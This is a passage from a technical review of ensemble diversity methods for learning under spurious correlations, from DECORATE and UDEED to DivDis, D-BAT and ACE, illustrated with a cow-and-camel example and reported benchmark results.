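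A diversity reward would do no harm if it changed only predictions that would otherwise be wrong. To check whether it did, Abe and colleagues took the test images on which rewarded ensembles disagreed most and found that a standard ensemble had classified most of them correctly.

In regression, an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low, so this explanation predicts that large networks could still benefit there, which Abe and colleagues confirmed. Jeffares and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Shi, Zhang and colleagues that adapts negative correlation learning to one regression task, counting people in photographs of crowds, and reduces the computation needed to train large networks. Abe and colleagues also found less harm in classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions.

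Combining networks with different designs can also produce diversity without a penalty. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles this way. Among networks of similar accuracy, mixing designs helped slightly. Choosing more accurate networks helped much more, even though their predictions were more alike.

### Selecting one member instead of averaging

A team using diversify-then-disambiguate can reply that these experiments measured the accuracy of averaged predictions, while the team intends to select one model. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and the other gives it 0.5, selecting the first avoids the drop to 0.74 that averaging would cause.

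This works only if the team can identify the better model. Brown and colleagues observe that one member may be more accurate than the whole ensemble on a given input, but that without a way to recognize that member, one could only choose at random, which is worse than averaging. Extra labels provide a way. With the animal and background rules, selecting one rule has a lower expected squared error on the target data than averaging the two if the team chooses the animal rule more than three times in four. One label for a mismatched picture is enough to achieve that rate, even if people mislabel 10 per cent of such pictures.

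The team can also reply that diversify-then-disambiguate rewards disagreement on unlabelled target data, whereas the experiments above rewarded it on labelled training examples. Under the team's method, predictions of y + 0.5 and y − 0.5 on the training examples would each incur a loss of 0.25, with no diversity reward to offset it. This largely answers the finding about joint training, including the poor accuracy of the individual networks.

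Abe and colleagues' survey of earlier work is compatible with this reply, since they found reports of significant gains only for small networks or for methods that used other training data. Unlabelled target images count as other training data, but they list D-BAT among the methods that had shown a benefit only for small networks.

Neither reply removes the problem with confident, correct predictions. Rewarding disagreement on all target pictures also pushes the models to disagree on the matched ones, which all four rules label correctly, so at least one model must become wrong or less confident. Selecting a model limits the damage only if that model remained accurate on the matched pictures.

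More seriously, two models can disagree without using different features. Suppose both networks classify by background. For a cow on sand, the first gives "camel" a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.55. The measured difference is large, but both return "camel", so neither is a better model to select.

The networks can return opposite labels while both rely on the background. For example, a different camera might have taken the target pictures and left a faint tint on them. One network could follow the background rule everywhere, while the other follows it on source pictures but reverses it on tinted ones. Both fit the source data perfectly and disagree on every target picture, whereas the animal and background rules disagree on only half. A training method that rewards maximum disagreement would score this pair higher, although neither network uses the animal.

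Subtracting a constant from each network's predictions, as Jeffares and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem, because both networks return "cow" for half the target pictures. Shuffling the backgrounds among the target pictures would reveal it, but the team would only think to do this if it already suspected the background. If the team labelled a single cow on sand, it would select the second network, which is wrong on every cow on grass and every camel on sand in the target data. Labelling a cow on grass as well would show that this network is unreliable too, but the team would have no accurate model to select.

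## Moving the disagreement onto unlabelled data, 2003 to 2018

Rewarding classifiers for disagreeing on labelled examples conflicts with training them to fit those examples. Between 2003 and 2018, three methods avoided this conflict by encouraging disagreement on inputs that no person had labelled. Their designers wanted to make the ensemble more accurate rather than to choose between rival rules.

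### DECORATE

Melville and Mooney (2003), in *Constructing Diverse Classifier Ensembles using Artificial Training Examples*, introduced DECORATE, which invents its own extra inputs. It builds an ensemble one classifier at a time:

1. Train the first classifier on the real labelled examples.
2. Generate as many artificial inputs as there are real examples, drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data.
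3. Give the artificial inputs labels that contradict the current ensemble.
4. Train a new classifier on the real and artificial examples together.
5. Keep the new classifier unless it raises the ensemble's error on the real examples. Discard the artificial examples and go back to step 2.

In the main tests, the algorithm stopped at 15 classifiers or 50 attempts. The ensemble's answer is the label with the highest average probability.

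Step 3 chooses each label y with a probability proportional to 1/P(y), where P(y) is the probability that the ensemble gives to y. With two labels, this swaps their probabilities. If the ensemble gives a picture a 90 per cent probability of being a cow and a 10 per cent probability of being a camel, step 3 labels it "camel" nine times in ten.

Suppose the source data contain six cows on grass and six camels on sand, and the first classifier is a decision tree that learns to label grass as cow and sand as camel. DECORATE samples the animal and the background independently, so its 12 artificial pictures include, on average, three of each combination. The tree assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so DECORATE gives almost every artificial picture the opposite label to the tree's prediction.

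| Picture | Real labels | Artificial labels | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 6 cow | 3 camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | 6 camel | 3 cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | none | 3 cow | cow |
| Camel on grass | none | 3 camel | camel |

The majority labels match the animal rule, so the second tree learns it. If the first tree had learned the animal rule, the second would have learned the background rule. DECORATE has no way to identify the correct rule, and averaging the trees' predictions does not help here. For a cow on sand, the first tree gives "cow" a probability of 0 and the second gives it 9/12, or 0.75. The average is 0.375, so the pair still returns "camel".

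The example works because the features are already separate. Melville and Mooney treated features as independent because estimating how they vary together takes time and a lot of data. In a real photograph the features are pixels, and sampling each one independently would produce noise rather than an image of a cow on sand.

They tested DECORATE with decision trees on 15 standard datasets. The table compares DECORATE's error with that of a single tree, bagging and AdaBoost (a standard form of boosting), as a geometric average over the datasets.

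| Share of training data used | Against one tree | Against bagging | Against AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% lower | 13% lower | 12% lower |
| 5% | 19% lower | 14% lower | 12% lower |
| 20% | 17% lower | 10% lower | 6% lower |
| 100% | 17% lower | 4% lower | 10% higher |

DECORATE's advantage over bagging and boosting was largest with little data, as Melville and Mooney had predicted. Bagging and boosting create variety by resampling or reweighting the real examples, so they are limited when there are few. In *Creating Diversity In Ensembles Using Artificial Data*, Melville and Mooney (2004) later compared DECORATE with AdaBoost on 33 full datasets. They found no significant difference on 25, and each method won on four of the other eight.

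They attributed the results to diversity, but their evidence for this is mixed. When they varied the number of artificial examples, diversity correlated at 0.62 with the gap between the members' average error and the ensemble's error, but at only 0.16 with the ensemble's improvement over a single tree trained on the real data. Contradictory labels probably make the individual members worse, so the ensemble has more errors to correct but does not end up much better than the single tree.

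### UDEED

The 2003 paper suggested replacing artificial inputs with real unlabelled data. Zhang and Zhou did this in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity* (2009) with a method called UDEED, which they published at a conference in 2010. Unlike DECORATE, UDEED never labels the extra inputs.

Zhang and Zhou start from the problem that classifiers with perfect accuracy on the labelled data cannot disagree on it. They imagine four such classifiers, A, B, C and D. They argue that if A and B also agree on the unlabelled data while C and D sometimes differ, C and D should form the better ensemble.

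This follows from the ambiguity identity only if the two pairs have the same average error on the unlabelled data, which perfect scores on labelled data do not guarantee. For instance, two copies of the "animal" rule never disagree, but they are more accurate on the target data than the "both" and "either" rules, which do disagree.

In UDEED, each member f returns a number between −1 and +1. Its sign gives the label and its size the member's confidence. If "cow" is positive, an output of 0.8 means a 90 per cent probability of "cow". Training minimizes

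average loss of the members on labelled data + γ · average of fₚ(x)f_q(x),

where the second average covers every pair of members and every unlabelled input. The product is close to 1 when two members confidently agree, close to −1 when they confidently disagree, and close to 0 when either is unsure. Zhang and Zhou set γ to 1 throughout.

The ensemble members were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Each first trained on its own random resample of the labelled examples. This initial variety matters because two identical members would receive identical gradients and stay identical.

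Gradient descent then ran in two stages. The first computed the product term on the labelled inputs, without their labels. The second started from the resulting weights and computed the product term on the unlabelled inputs. Zhang and Zhou separated the stages to give the labelled data priority. The ensemble adds up its members' outputs and returns the sign of the total, so more confident members have more influence.

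### Tests on 25 datasets

Zhang and Zhou used 25 two-class datasets, ranging from 57 to 581,012 examples. They set aside a random half of each for testing and kept the labels for a quarter of the rest. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

With 20 members, UDEED was significantly more accurate on 16 datasets than the same ensemble without a diversity term, tied on six and lost on three. Against a version that applied the term only to labelled inputs, it won on 14, tied on eight and lost on three. Against AdaBoost, it won on 13, tied on seven and lost on five.

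Ten of the 16 gains over the version without a diversity term were smaller than one percentage point. The three largest were 12.7 points on a breast cancer dataset, 7.3 on radar signals and 6.9 on RNA sequences. But the version that used only labelled inputs achieved between two thirds and four fifths of each of these three gains. The dilemma apparently did not constrain the ensembles on these datasets, perhaps because the logistic regressions did not fit the labelled examples perfectly, so they could still differ on them. The rest of each gain may not come entirely from the unlabelled data, since the second stage also gave the ensemble more training steps.

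The gains mostly shrank as the ensemble grew. On the breast cancer data, the gain fell from 12.7 points with 20 members to 7.5 with 50 and 4.7 with 100. This is probably because the loss divides each member's gradient by the number of members. With a fixed step size and at most 25 steps, members of a large ensemble could hardly change from their starting parameters.

### When the term falls but disagreement does not rise

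Zhang and Zhou also measured how often pairs of members disagreed on the test data, before and after the two stages of gradient descent. With 20 members, disagreement rose significantly on 15 datasets, did not change significantly on six and fell on four.

Accuracy did not rise and fall with disagreement. Compared with the version without a diversity term, accuracy rose on three of the four datasets where disagreement fell. On all three datasets where accuracy fell, disagreement rose. Disagreement did not change significantly on the breast cancer and RNA data, which had two of the three largest accuracy gains.

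The product term can fall without any member changing its label. If two members both return 0.9, their product is 0.81. If both become less confident and return 0.3, it drops to 0.09, although they still agree. Some algebra shows how strongly the term favours this. For m members with mean output f̄ on an input, the average product over pairs is

f̄² − ambiguity/(m − 1).

The squared mean and the ambiguity have equal weight when there are two members, but with 20 members the ambiguity has only a nineteenth of the squared mean's weight. If all 20 are certain of the same label, the average product is 1. It falls to 0 if they all become completely unsure, and to −1/19 if they split into two groups of ten that are certain of opposite labels. Making every member unsure therefore achieves 95 per cent of the largest possible reduction.

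Two members can also become less confident before they begin to disagree. Suppose both start with the background rule and return −0.80 and −0.70 for an unlabelled cow on sand. If their outputs can move freely, each gradient step subtracts a fixed fraction of the other member's output. With a fraction of one quarter, they change as follows:

| Steps | First output | Second output | Product | Labels |
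|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.70 | 0.56 | camel, camel |
| 4 | −0.36 | −0.12 | 0.04 | camel, camel |
| 6 | −0.32 | 0.06 | −0.02 | camel, cow |
| 8 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.08 | camel, cow |

After four steps, the product has fallen by more than 90 per cent, but the labels have not changed. Training that stopped there would have reduced the loss without producing any disagreement.

This explains how the term could fall without more disagreement, but not why disagreement fell on four datasets. The other part of the loss may be responsible, because although the members began on different resamples, gradient descent then fitted them all to the same labelled examples, which would make them more alike. Either way, a team would have to compare the labels the members assign, because a lower value of the term is not evidence that they have learned different rules.

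### Semi-supervised negative correlation learning

Chen and colleagues applied the negative correlation penalty, which rewards distance from the ensemble's mean, to labelled and unlabelled inputs separately. With N labelled and V unlabelled inputs, the loss of network i is

(1/N) Σ(fᵢ − y)² − (λ₁/N) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² − (λ₂/V) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²,

where the first two sums cover the labelled inputs and the third covers the unlabelled ones. Setting λ₂ to zero gives back the original method.

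They derived a limit on the two strengths,

λ₁ + λ₂ < (M/(M − 1))²,

where M is the number of networks. This is about 1.09 for their ensembles of 25. They acknowledged that the loss may lack a minimum even within this limit, so they kept the sum below 1.

The derivation treats each hidden unit as equally active on labelled and unlabelled inputs. If a unit responds only to unlabelled inputs, the squared error does not limit its weights, and with any positive λ₂ the networks can keep lowering their loss by giving it larger weights of opposite sign. One network could return 100 for a cow on sand and another −100 while both fit the source pictures perfectly. UDEED avoids this because its outputs stay between −1 and +1.

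Chen and colleagues assume that the unlabelled data follow a distribution or trend similar to that of the labelled data. In one demonstration, they tested this assumption by training networks on noisy points from a wave-shaped curve, after removing the labelled points from one stretch and putting 2,000 unlabelled points there. The ensemble's predictions in the gap became much more accurate, and the error fell as they added unlabelled points.

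They explain that the extra diversity compensated for the members' larger errors in the gap. This explanation is incomplete, because extra diversity can offset extra error without improving the ensemble's prediction, as in learner collusion. The ensemble's mean prediction must also have moved closer to the curve. The networks had only four to ten hidden units each, so their smoothness may have extended the trend from the labelled points on either side into the gap.

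On 14 real regression datasets, each tested with four shares of labelled data, the method had the lowest error among four semi-supervised methods in 41 of 56 comparisons. It also beat ordinary negative correlation learning on all but one dataset, where they tied. On 12 classification datasets, it came first in 17 of 36 comparisons, and no other method came first in more than six. It was significantly better than UDEED when 10 or 20 per cent of the training data had labels, but not at 5 per cent. Unlabelled data usually helped most when labels were few.

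Chen and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the labelled data and measuring the error on the rest. This could not identify a useful λ₂ on the cow and camel source pictures, because all four rules would score equally well.

### UDEED's term on the four rules

If "cow" is +1 and "camel" is −1, the product of two rules' predictions is +1 on a picture where they agree and −1 where they disagree. UDEED's term is the average of this product over the unlabelled data, which is 1 − 2d if the rules disagree on a fraction d of it.

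The "animal" and "background" rules disagree on half of the target data, as do the "both" and "either" rules, so the term is 0 for each pair. Two copies of the same rule score 1, and every other pair scores 0.5. UDEED would therefore favour the two pairs that disagree most, but the term would not distinguish the pair containing the correct rule from the other.

This calculation gives UDEED unlabelled pictures from the target data, but in Zhang and Zhou's tests the labelled, unlabelled and test data were random parts of the same dataset. Here, that would mean using unlabelled source pictures, which are all matched. Every pair of rules would then score 1, and the term could fall only if the members became less sure of pictures they already labelled correctly. DivDis and D-BAT later used unlabelled data on which the competing rules could differ.

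UDEED also has its members vote, whereas DivDis selects one model. The votes of the animal and background rules cancel out on every mismatched picture, so UDEED can train a member that classifies all the target data correctly and still produce no prediction for half of it.

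## DivDis and D-BAT compared with the older methods

In February 2022, two groups independently proposed ways to train models that fit the same source data but disagree on unlabelled target data. Lee and colleagues, at Stanford University, called their method DivDis, for "diversify and disambiguate". Pagliardini and colleagues, most of them at EPFL in Switzerland, called theirs D-BAT, for "diversity by disagreement training".

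### DivDis step by step

DivDis trains one network with several heads, which are output layers that share the rest of the network. Each head is a candidate rule. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples.
2. On the source batch, measure each head's classification loss.
3. On the target batch, measure the mutual information between each pair of heads, and how far each head's mix of labels is from an expected mix.
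4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce a weighted sum of these three quantities, and go back to step 1 until training converges.
5. Rank the target examples by how much the heads' predictions differ, and ask a person to label the top m.
6. Keep the head that is most accurate on those m examples.

The weighted sum in step 4 is

Σ (source loss of head i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ D(i),

where I(i, j) is the mutual information and D(i) is the distance from the expected mix of labels. If p(a, b) is the share of target examples to which head i gives label a and head j gives label b, then

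I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

It is zero when one head's label is no help in predicting the other's.

Lee and colleagues considered simply rewarding disagreement, but a second head could then use the same features as the first and return the opposite answer on every target example. This problem resembles learner collusion. Minimizing mutual information avoids it because each of two opposite heads can be predicted perfectly from the other, so they are penalized as much as two identical heads.

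A head could also reach zero mutual information with every other head by labeling every target picture "camel". The term D(i) penalizes such lopsided labeling. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and here it compares the head's mix of labels with an expected mix. The expected mix can match that of the source data if the team thinks the target data are similar.

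The table shows these quantities, in nats, for the four cow and camel rules on the target data, with an expected mix of half cows and half camels.

| Pair of rules | Disagreement | Mutual information | D, summed over the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Both and either | ½ | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| Animal or background, with both or either | ¼ | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Animal twice, or background twice | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
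| Both twice, or either twice | 0 | 0.562 | 0.262 |

Plain disagreement gives the pair "animal and background" the same score as the pair "both and either". Mutual information favours "animal and background", because the animal in a target picture provides no information about the background. The "both" and "either" rules are related, because whenever the "both" rule returns "cow", the "either" rule does too.

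Heads can also lower their mutual information by making less confident predictions. Suppose both heads start with the background rule and then give each label a probability of one half on every mismatched picture. Their mutual information falls from 0.693 to 0.131, although neither has learned anything about animals. UDEED's product term had the same weakness.

### D-BAT step by step

D-BAT starts from an upper limit on a model's error. If some rule fits both the source and the target data perfectly, it must be one of the rules that fit the source data, though we don't know which. A first model's error on the target data therefore can't exceed the most it disagrees, on that data, with any rule that fits the source data.

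The background rule disagrees most with the animal rule, on half of the target data, so its error can be at most one half, which is its actual error. The animal rule has the same upper bound, but its error is zero. Cohn and colleagues used similar reasoning in 1994 when they bounded a surviving hypothesis's error by the share of inputs on which any surviving hypotheses disagree.

Pagliardini and colleagues took the idea from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how to transfer a model from one distribution to another. They adapted a measure called discrepancy, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh had used in 2009, by considering only rules that fit the source data. To estimate the limit, they train a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible:

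1. Train the first model on the source data in the ordinary way, then leave it unchanged.
2. Start a second model from random weights and train it to reduce its source loss plus α times its agreement with the first model on unlabelled data.
3. To add more models, train each one in turn against all the earlier ones.
4. Average the models' predictions, or select one model if labelled target data are available.

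If the two models give "cow" probabilities of p₁ and p₂, their agreement on a picture is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models would return different labels if each drew its label at random according to its own prediction.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this makes the two models use different features in a case that closely matches the cow and camel example. Two features predict the source labels perfectly, the first model uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data contain only mismatched examples. The best second model then uses only the other feature, so if the first has learned the background rule, the second learns the animal rule. But if the first had learned the "both" rule, the same loss would lead the second to the "either" rule. D-BAT therefore relies on simplicity bias to give the first model a rule based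 on a single feature.

The theorem leaves out matched pictures, on which disagreement is harmful. Suppose they make up half of the unlabelled data, and the first model is certain of their correct labels. If the second model gives those labels a probability of p, training minimizes −ln p − (α/2) ln(1 − p), which gives

p = 1/(1 + α/2).

With α = 0.1, p is 0.95, and with α = 1 it is 0.67. Above α = 2, the second model would return the wrong label for every matched picture. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 1 down to 0.000001. For Waterbirds they chose 0.0001, which would have almost no effect on p.

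This calculation assumes that the model can't tell source pictures from target pictures. If it can, as with the tinted pictures earlier, it can fit the source labels and reverse its answers on the target data. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce different features when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature. They suggest this is one reason large networks needed a smaller α.

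They also tried training both models at once but found it unstable. It tended to produce two fairly complicated rules and lose the simplest one, which they wanted to keep because it could be correct.

### The older counterparts of the diversity terms

Both methods combine a loss on labelled data with a diversity term on unlabelled data, as UDEED did. Chen and colleagues' semi-supervised version of negative correlation learning has the same form if its penalty on labelled data is removed. D-BAT's sequential training resembles that of DECORATE, which trained each new classifier on artificial examples whose labels contradicted the existing ensemble. D-BAT uses real examples instead of artificial ones, and a penalty instead of contradictory labels.

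Keeping the first model fixed addresses part of UDEED's problem with low-confidence members. The first model stays confident, so the second can keep lowering its loss until it confidently predicts the opposite label. If the first model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, the agreement term falls from 1.71 to 0.69 as the second model's probability for "cow" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and to 0.20 at 0.1.

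An alternative is to make the models' weights different instead of their predictions, but two networks with quite different weights can compute the same function. Pagliardini and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which Saito and colleagues (2017) developed and which is related to co-training, but could not get it to learn a model that worked on their target task.

Lee and colleagues compare their diversity term to a criterion for choosing queries that Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues described in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). Both use mutual information. The 2011 criterion measures it between an example's label and the unknown correct model, which gives how much the label is expected to reveal about which model is right. The learner then chooses the example with the highest value. DivDis measures mutual information between two heads' predictions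 over the whole target set, and training lowers it.

In the cow and camel example, if the animal and background rules are equally likely to be correct, a label for a cow on sand provides one bit of information and a label for a matched picture provides none. The same is true of the "both" and "either" rules. The query criterion therefore has the same value for both pairs, but the mutual information between heads is 0 for the animal and background rules and 0.085 nats for the "both" and "either" rules.

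Lee and colleagues cite Krogh and Vedelsby for the claim that ensembles work best when their members make independent errors, and cite Cohn and Hanneke on active learning. Pagliardini and colleagues cite Ueda and Nakano's decomposition of ensemble error and Breiman's 1996 paper on bagging. Neither paper cites query by committee, co-training, negative correlation learning or UDEED.

### The query step

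The last steps of DivDis resemble query by committee, but the committee is fixed. A team chooses all m examples at once and uses their labels only to decide which existing head to keep.

DivDis ranks examples by the total distance between the heads' probabilities, so examples on which the heads confidently disagree rank highest. Aggressive co-testing chose its queries in a similar way, and Muslea and colleagues had already used the rule of keeping the classifier that made the fewest mistakes on the queried examples.

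The top m examples are not a random sample of the disputed ones. If the heads disagree slightly more confidently about cows on sand than about camels on grass, a team could label 16 cows on sand and learn no more than it would from labelling one, unless some labels were wrong.

A team can also choose a head without any target labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On images that combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, one head used the digit and the other used the photograph. A person who knew that the photograph was the intended feature could pick the right head from one source image. Grad-CAM works for the animal and background rules, but it would not easily separate the "both" rule from the "either" rule, since each uses the whole picture.

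### When neither head is correct

Suppose the label "cow" means "cow at pasture", so the "both" rule is correct. DivDis still favours the animal and background pair, because its diversity score does not depend on the correct labels. The animal rule is wrong only on cows on sand, and the background rule only on camels on grass, so each is 75 per cent accurate on the target data.

DivDis keeps the background rule if a person labels a cow on sand "camel", and the animal rule if the person instead labels a camel on grass "camel". If the person gives both labels, the two rules tie. No set of labels can give DivDis a head with more than 75 per cent accuracy, but query by committee would reach the "both" rule with the same two labels because that rule would still be in its version space.

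The team can at least tell from the tie that neither head is right. The term D(i) can make matters worse, because the "both" rule labels only a quarter of the target pictures "cow", and D(i) penalizes it for this when the expected share is one half.

The two heads are still useful, because the "both" rule returns "cow" exactly when both heads do. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a set of distinct concepts could serve as a basis for building the intended one. A person would still have to work out how to combine them.

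### What the original experiments tested

DivDis and D-BAT are more than four years old, and newer methods use them as baselines. Their early results are still useful as tests of the ideas they share with older methods.

In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues removed every training picture from Waterbirds whose bird and background didn't match. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a model classifies worst. All three methods in the table used two heads or two models.

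| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separately trained models | 34.8% |
| Separately trained models, with DivDis's selection step | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between the separately trained models barely helped, presumably because both relied on the background. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mutual information term, because DivDis also trained on unlabelled target pictures that the separate models did not receive.

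Once the heads differed, choosing between them took few labels. On the combined images of digits and vehicles, one label for a disputed image was enough to select the better head, while labelling randomly chosen images worked with 32. In the experiments with perfectly predictive spurious features, DivDis with four target labels outperformed two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

Lee and colleagues also prove a limit for random labels. If there are N heads and the best has an error lower than the next by Δ, then

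m = 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ²

labels are enough to select it with probability at least 1 − δ. For the animal and background rules, with Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this gives 36 labels. With error-free labels, five random pictures would actually be enough, because the chance that none of them is mismatched is only 1 in 32.

Too few heads can leave a feature undiscovered. In another test, each image combined four smaller ones from different datasets, and all four predicted the label perfectly in the source data. Lee and colleagues measured how well the best head learned each feature. The last column gives the accuracy they treated as the upper limit.

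| Feature | Two heads | Four heads | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photographs from CIFAR | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every feature, but even then the best head for the photographs was only slightly better than guessing. Having as many heads as features did not ensure that one head learned each feature.

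Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT's unlabelled data must match the target data. On images of digits and vehicles, an ordinary model scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. D-BAT's better model reached 73.3 per cent with unlabelled images from the target distribution, but 58.0 per cent when the cars and trucks in those images were replaced with other objects, such as frogs and cats. In a similar test with clothing instead of vehicles, accuracy fell less, from 94.8 to 89.0 per cent. The team chose the better model using a labelled validation set in which the digit no longer predicted the label, so these results depend on good model selection.

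### Which unlabelled data suit which method

Pagliardini and colleagues objected that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. If the unlabelled data contain only mismatched pictures, the animal and background rules always return opposite labels. The two rules then have the highest possible mutual information, even though they use different features.

This objection depends on the unlabelled data. The next table shows how the scores change with the share of mismatched pictures, again with an expected mix of half cows and half camels.

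| Share mismatched | Mutual information, animal and background | Mutual information, both and either | D for both and either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.131 | 0.241 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.018 | 0.633 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 |

At 75 per cent, mutual information alone ranks the wrong pair higher, and only adding the supposedly optional term D reverses the order. At 100 per cent, D with equal weights still ranks "animal and background" above "both and either", but no longer above the pair of the animal rule and the "both" rule.

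Benoit, Jiang and colleagues studied this dependence with points on a plane and with combined images in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023; presented at ICLR 2024). For the points, they proved that D-BAT finds the correct second classifier when all the unlabelled examples are mismatched, while a sequential version of DivDis finds it when half are. When all are mismatched, the sequential DivDis instead learns a diagonal boundary that mixes the two features.

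When half are mismatched, the second classifier they derive for D-BAT always predicts the opposite of the spurious one. It would therefore also be wrong on every training example, so the result describes a case in which disagreement outweighs the fit to the source data, as it does in the D-BAT calculation when α is greater than 2.

The image experiments showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suited each method, and changing the strength of the diversity term or the number of models did not recover the lost accuracy. This is a serious problem in practice, because the team would have to know how often the spurious feature fails before identifying that feature.

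### Diversity still depends on the learner

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large and diverse set of rules need not contain a good one. For n target examples and two labels, there can be 2n − 1 rules, any two of which disagree on at least half of the examples, with none more than 50 per cent accurate.

The cow and camel pictures provide a small case with n = 4. Suppose the network can tell target pictures from source pictures, so that the source labels no longer restrict its answers on the target data. These seven rules meet the condition:

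- always return "cow", or always return "camel"
- follow the background, or reverse it
- return "cow" only for matched pictures, or only for mismatched ones
- reverse the animal rule

Each is right on half of the target pictures, except the last, which is always wrong. DivDis's mutual information term doesn't exclude such rules either, because the reversed animal rule is as independent of the background rule as the animal rule is. In practice, a network usually labels matched target pictures like the source pictures they resemble, which leaves only the original four rules. This narrowing comes from the network's inductive bias, not from the diversity term.

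Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of network. Benoit and colleagues compared network designs and pretraining methods on Waterbirds and on photographs of household and office objects, and found that the second-best choice was 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best. No choice was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of which would work.

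Adding heads did not close the gap between DivDis and D-BAT. With its second-best network on the fully correlated Waterbirds data, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4 per cent with two heads and 48.4 per cent with five, while D-BAT stayed at 57.1 per cent. Extra heads had helped in the earlier test with four combined images, but each of those images contained four deliberately separate features. For all their figures, Benoit and colleagues also assume that someone always picks the best head, so an ordinary selection step could only do worse.

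The best network can even depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training data. In one, the correct labels always opposed a rule that a simple network tended to learn first. In the other, they always opposed a rule that a ResNet-18 tended to learn first. D-BAT's test accuracy was as follows:

| Unlabelled data oppose the first rule of | Simple network | ResNet-18 |
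|---|---|---|
| The simple network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT trains the second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled examples, whether the first is right or wrong, so it works best when the first is wrong on all of them. Query by committee also depends on its hypothesis class, but each label at least eliminates the hypotheses that contradict it.

### Later methods

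ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues proposed in 2025, asks the heads to disagree on only part of the target data. The user sets a lower limit on the share of examples on which the correct rules differ. For two heads, each training step does the following:

1. Find the target examples that the first head is most likely to label "cow" and the second "camel".
2. Find those that the first head is most likely to label "camel" and the second "cow".
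3. Train the heads to give these labels with more confidence, while they also continue to fit the source data.

The number of examples in each group depends on the lower limit, which rises gradually during training. Like DECORATE, ACE assigns labels that make its heads contradict each other, but it assigns them to real examples. As in co-training, the heads train on their own most confident labels. Because ACE leaves out the other target examples, it does not directly train the heads to disagree about matched pictures.

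In a batch of 100 target pictures with a lower limit of 50 per cent, ACE requires 25 pictures in each group. The animal and background rules meet this requirement, with 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. The "both" and "either" rules can't, because whenever they disagree, the "both" rule returns "camel" and the "either" rule returns "cow". Requiring equal groups would therefore favour the animal and background rules. Daniels and colleagues also use a version for unbalanced data that counts disagreements in either direction together, under which the two pairs tie again.

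They tested ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six image and text datasets, and varied the share of mismatched target examples from 10 to 100 per cent. DivDis did best at 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100 per cent, in line with Benoit and colleagues' results. ACE with a lower limit of 10 per cent beat the other methods when 10 per cent of examples were mismatched. With a lower limit of 50 per cent, it beat them at 50 per cent and above but did poorly below that. ACE is more adaptable, but a user who sets the limit too high still forces the heads to disagree where they should not. The test used the correct target labels to match heads to features, so it measured what the heads had learned, not how easily a person could choose between them. Some of the researchers work at Aligned AI, and the paper describes ACE as patent pending.

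The methods also differ in how a team can tune them. Lee and colleagues found that settings which gave DivDis high accuracy on held-back source data also gave it high accuracy on the target data in the ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA datasets, whose source data include some mismatched examples. If the source data contain none, the four rules have the same source accuracy, so a team can't use it to choose between them. ACE instead uses its full loss, which includes the disagreement on unlabelled data, computed on held-back source and target examples.

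Training models to disagree on a supplied set of unfamiliar examples also takes a lot of computation, according to Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. DivDis limits this by sharing most of the network among its members, and a training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one. D-BAT has to train a complete new model for each member.

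*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduced HyRe, which has no diversity term. HyRe adds a different fixed random function to each head and trains all the heads on the same data. Given a few target labels, it weights each head in proportion to e^(−L), where L is the number of those labels the head got wrong.

Suppose four heads have learned the four cow and camel rules, and a person correctly labels one cow on sand and one camel on grass. HyRe then gives the animal rule a weight of 0.53, the "both" and "either" rules 0.20 each, and the background rule 0.07. Query by committee would have removed the other three rules. HyRe needs more labels to reach the same certainty, but one labelling mistake can't permanently eliminate the correct rule. However, weighting can't recover a rule that no combination of the heads can express. The researchers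 also acknowledge that training without a diversity term can produce heads that are all alike.

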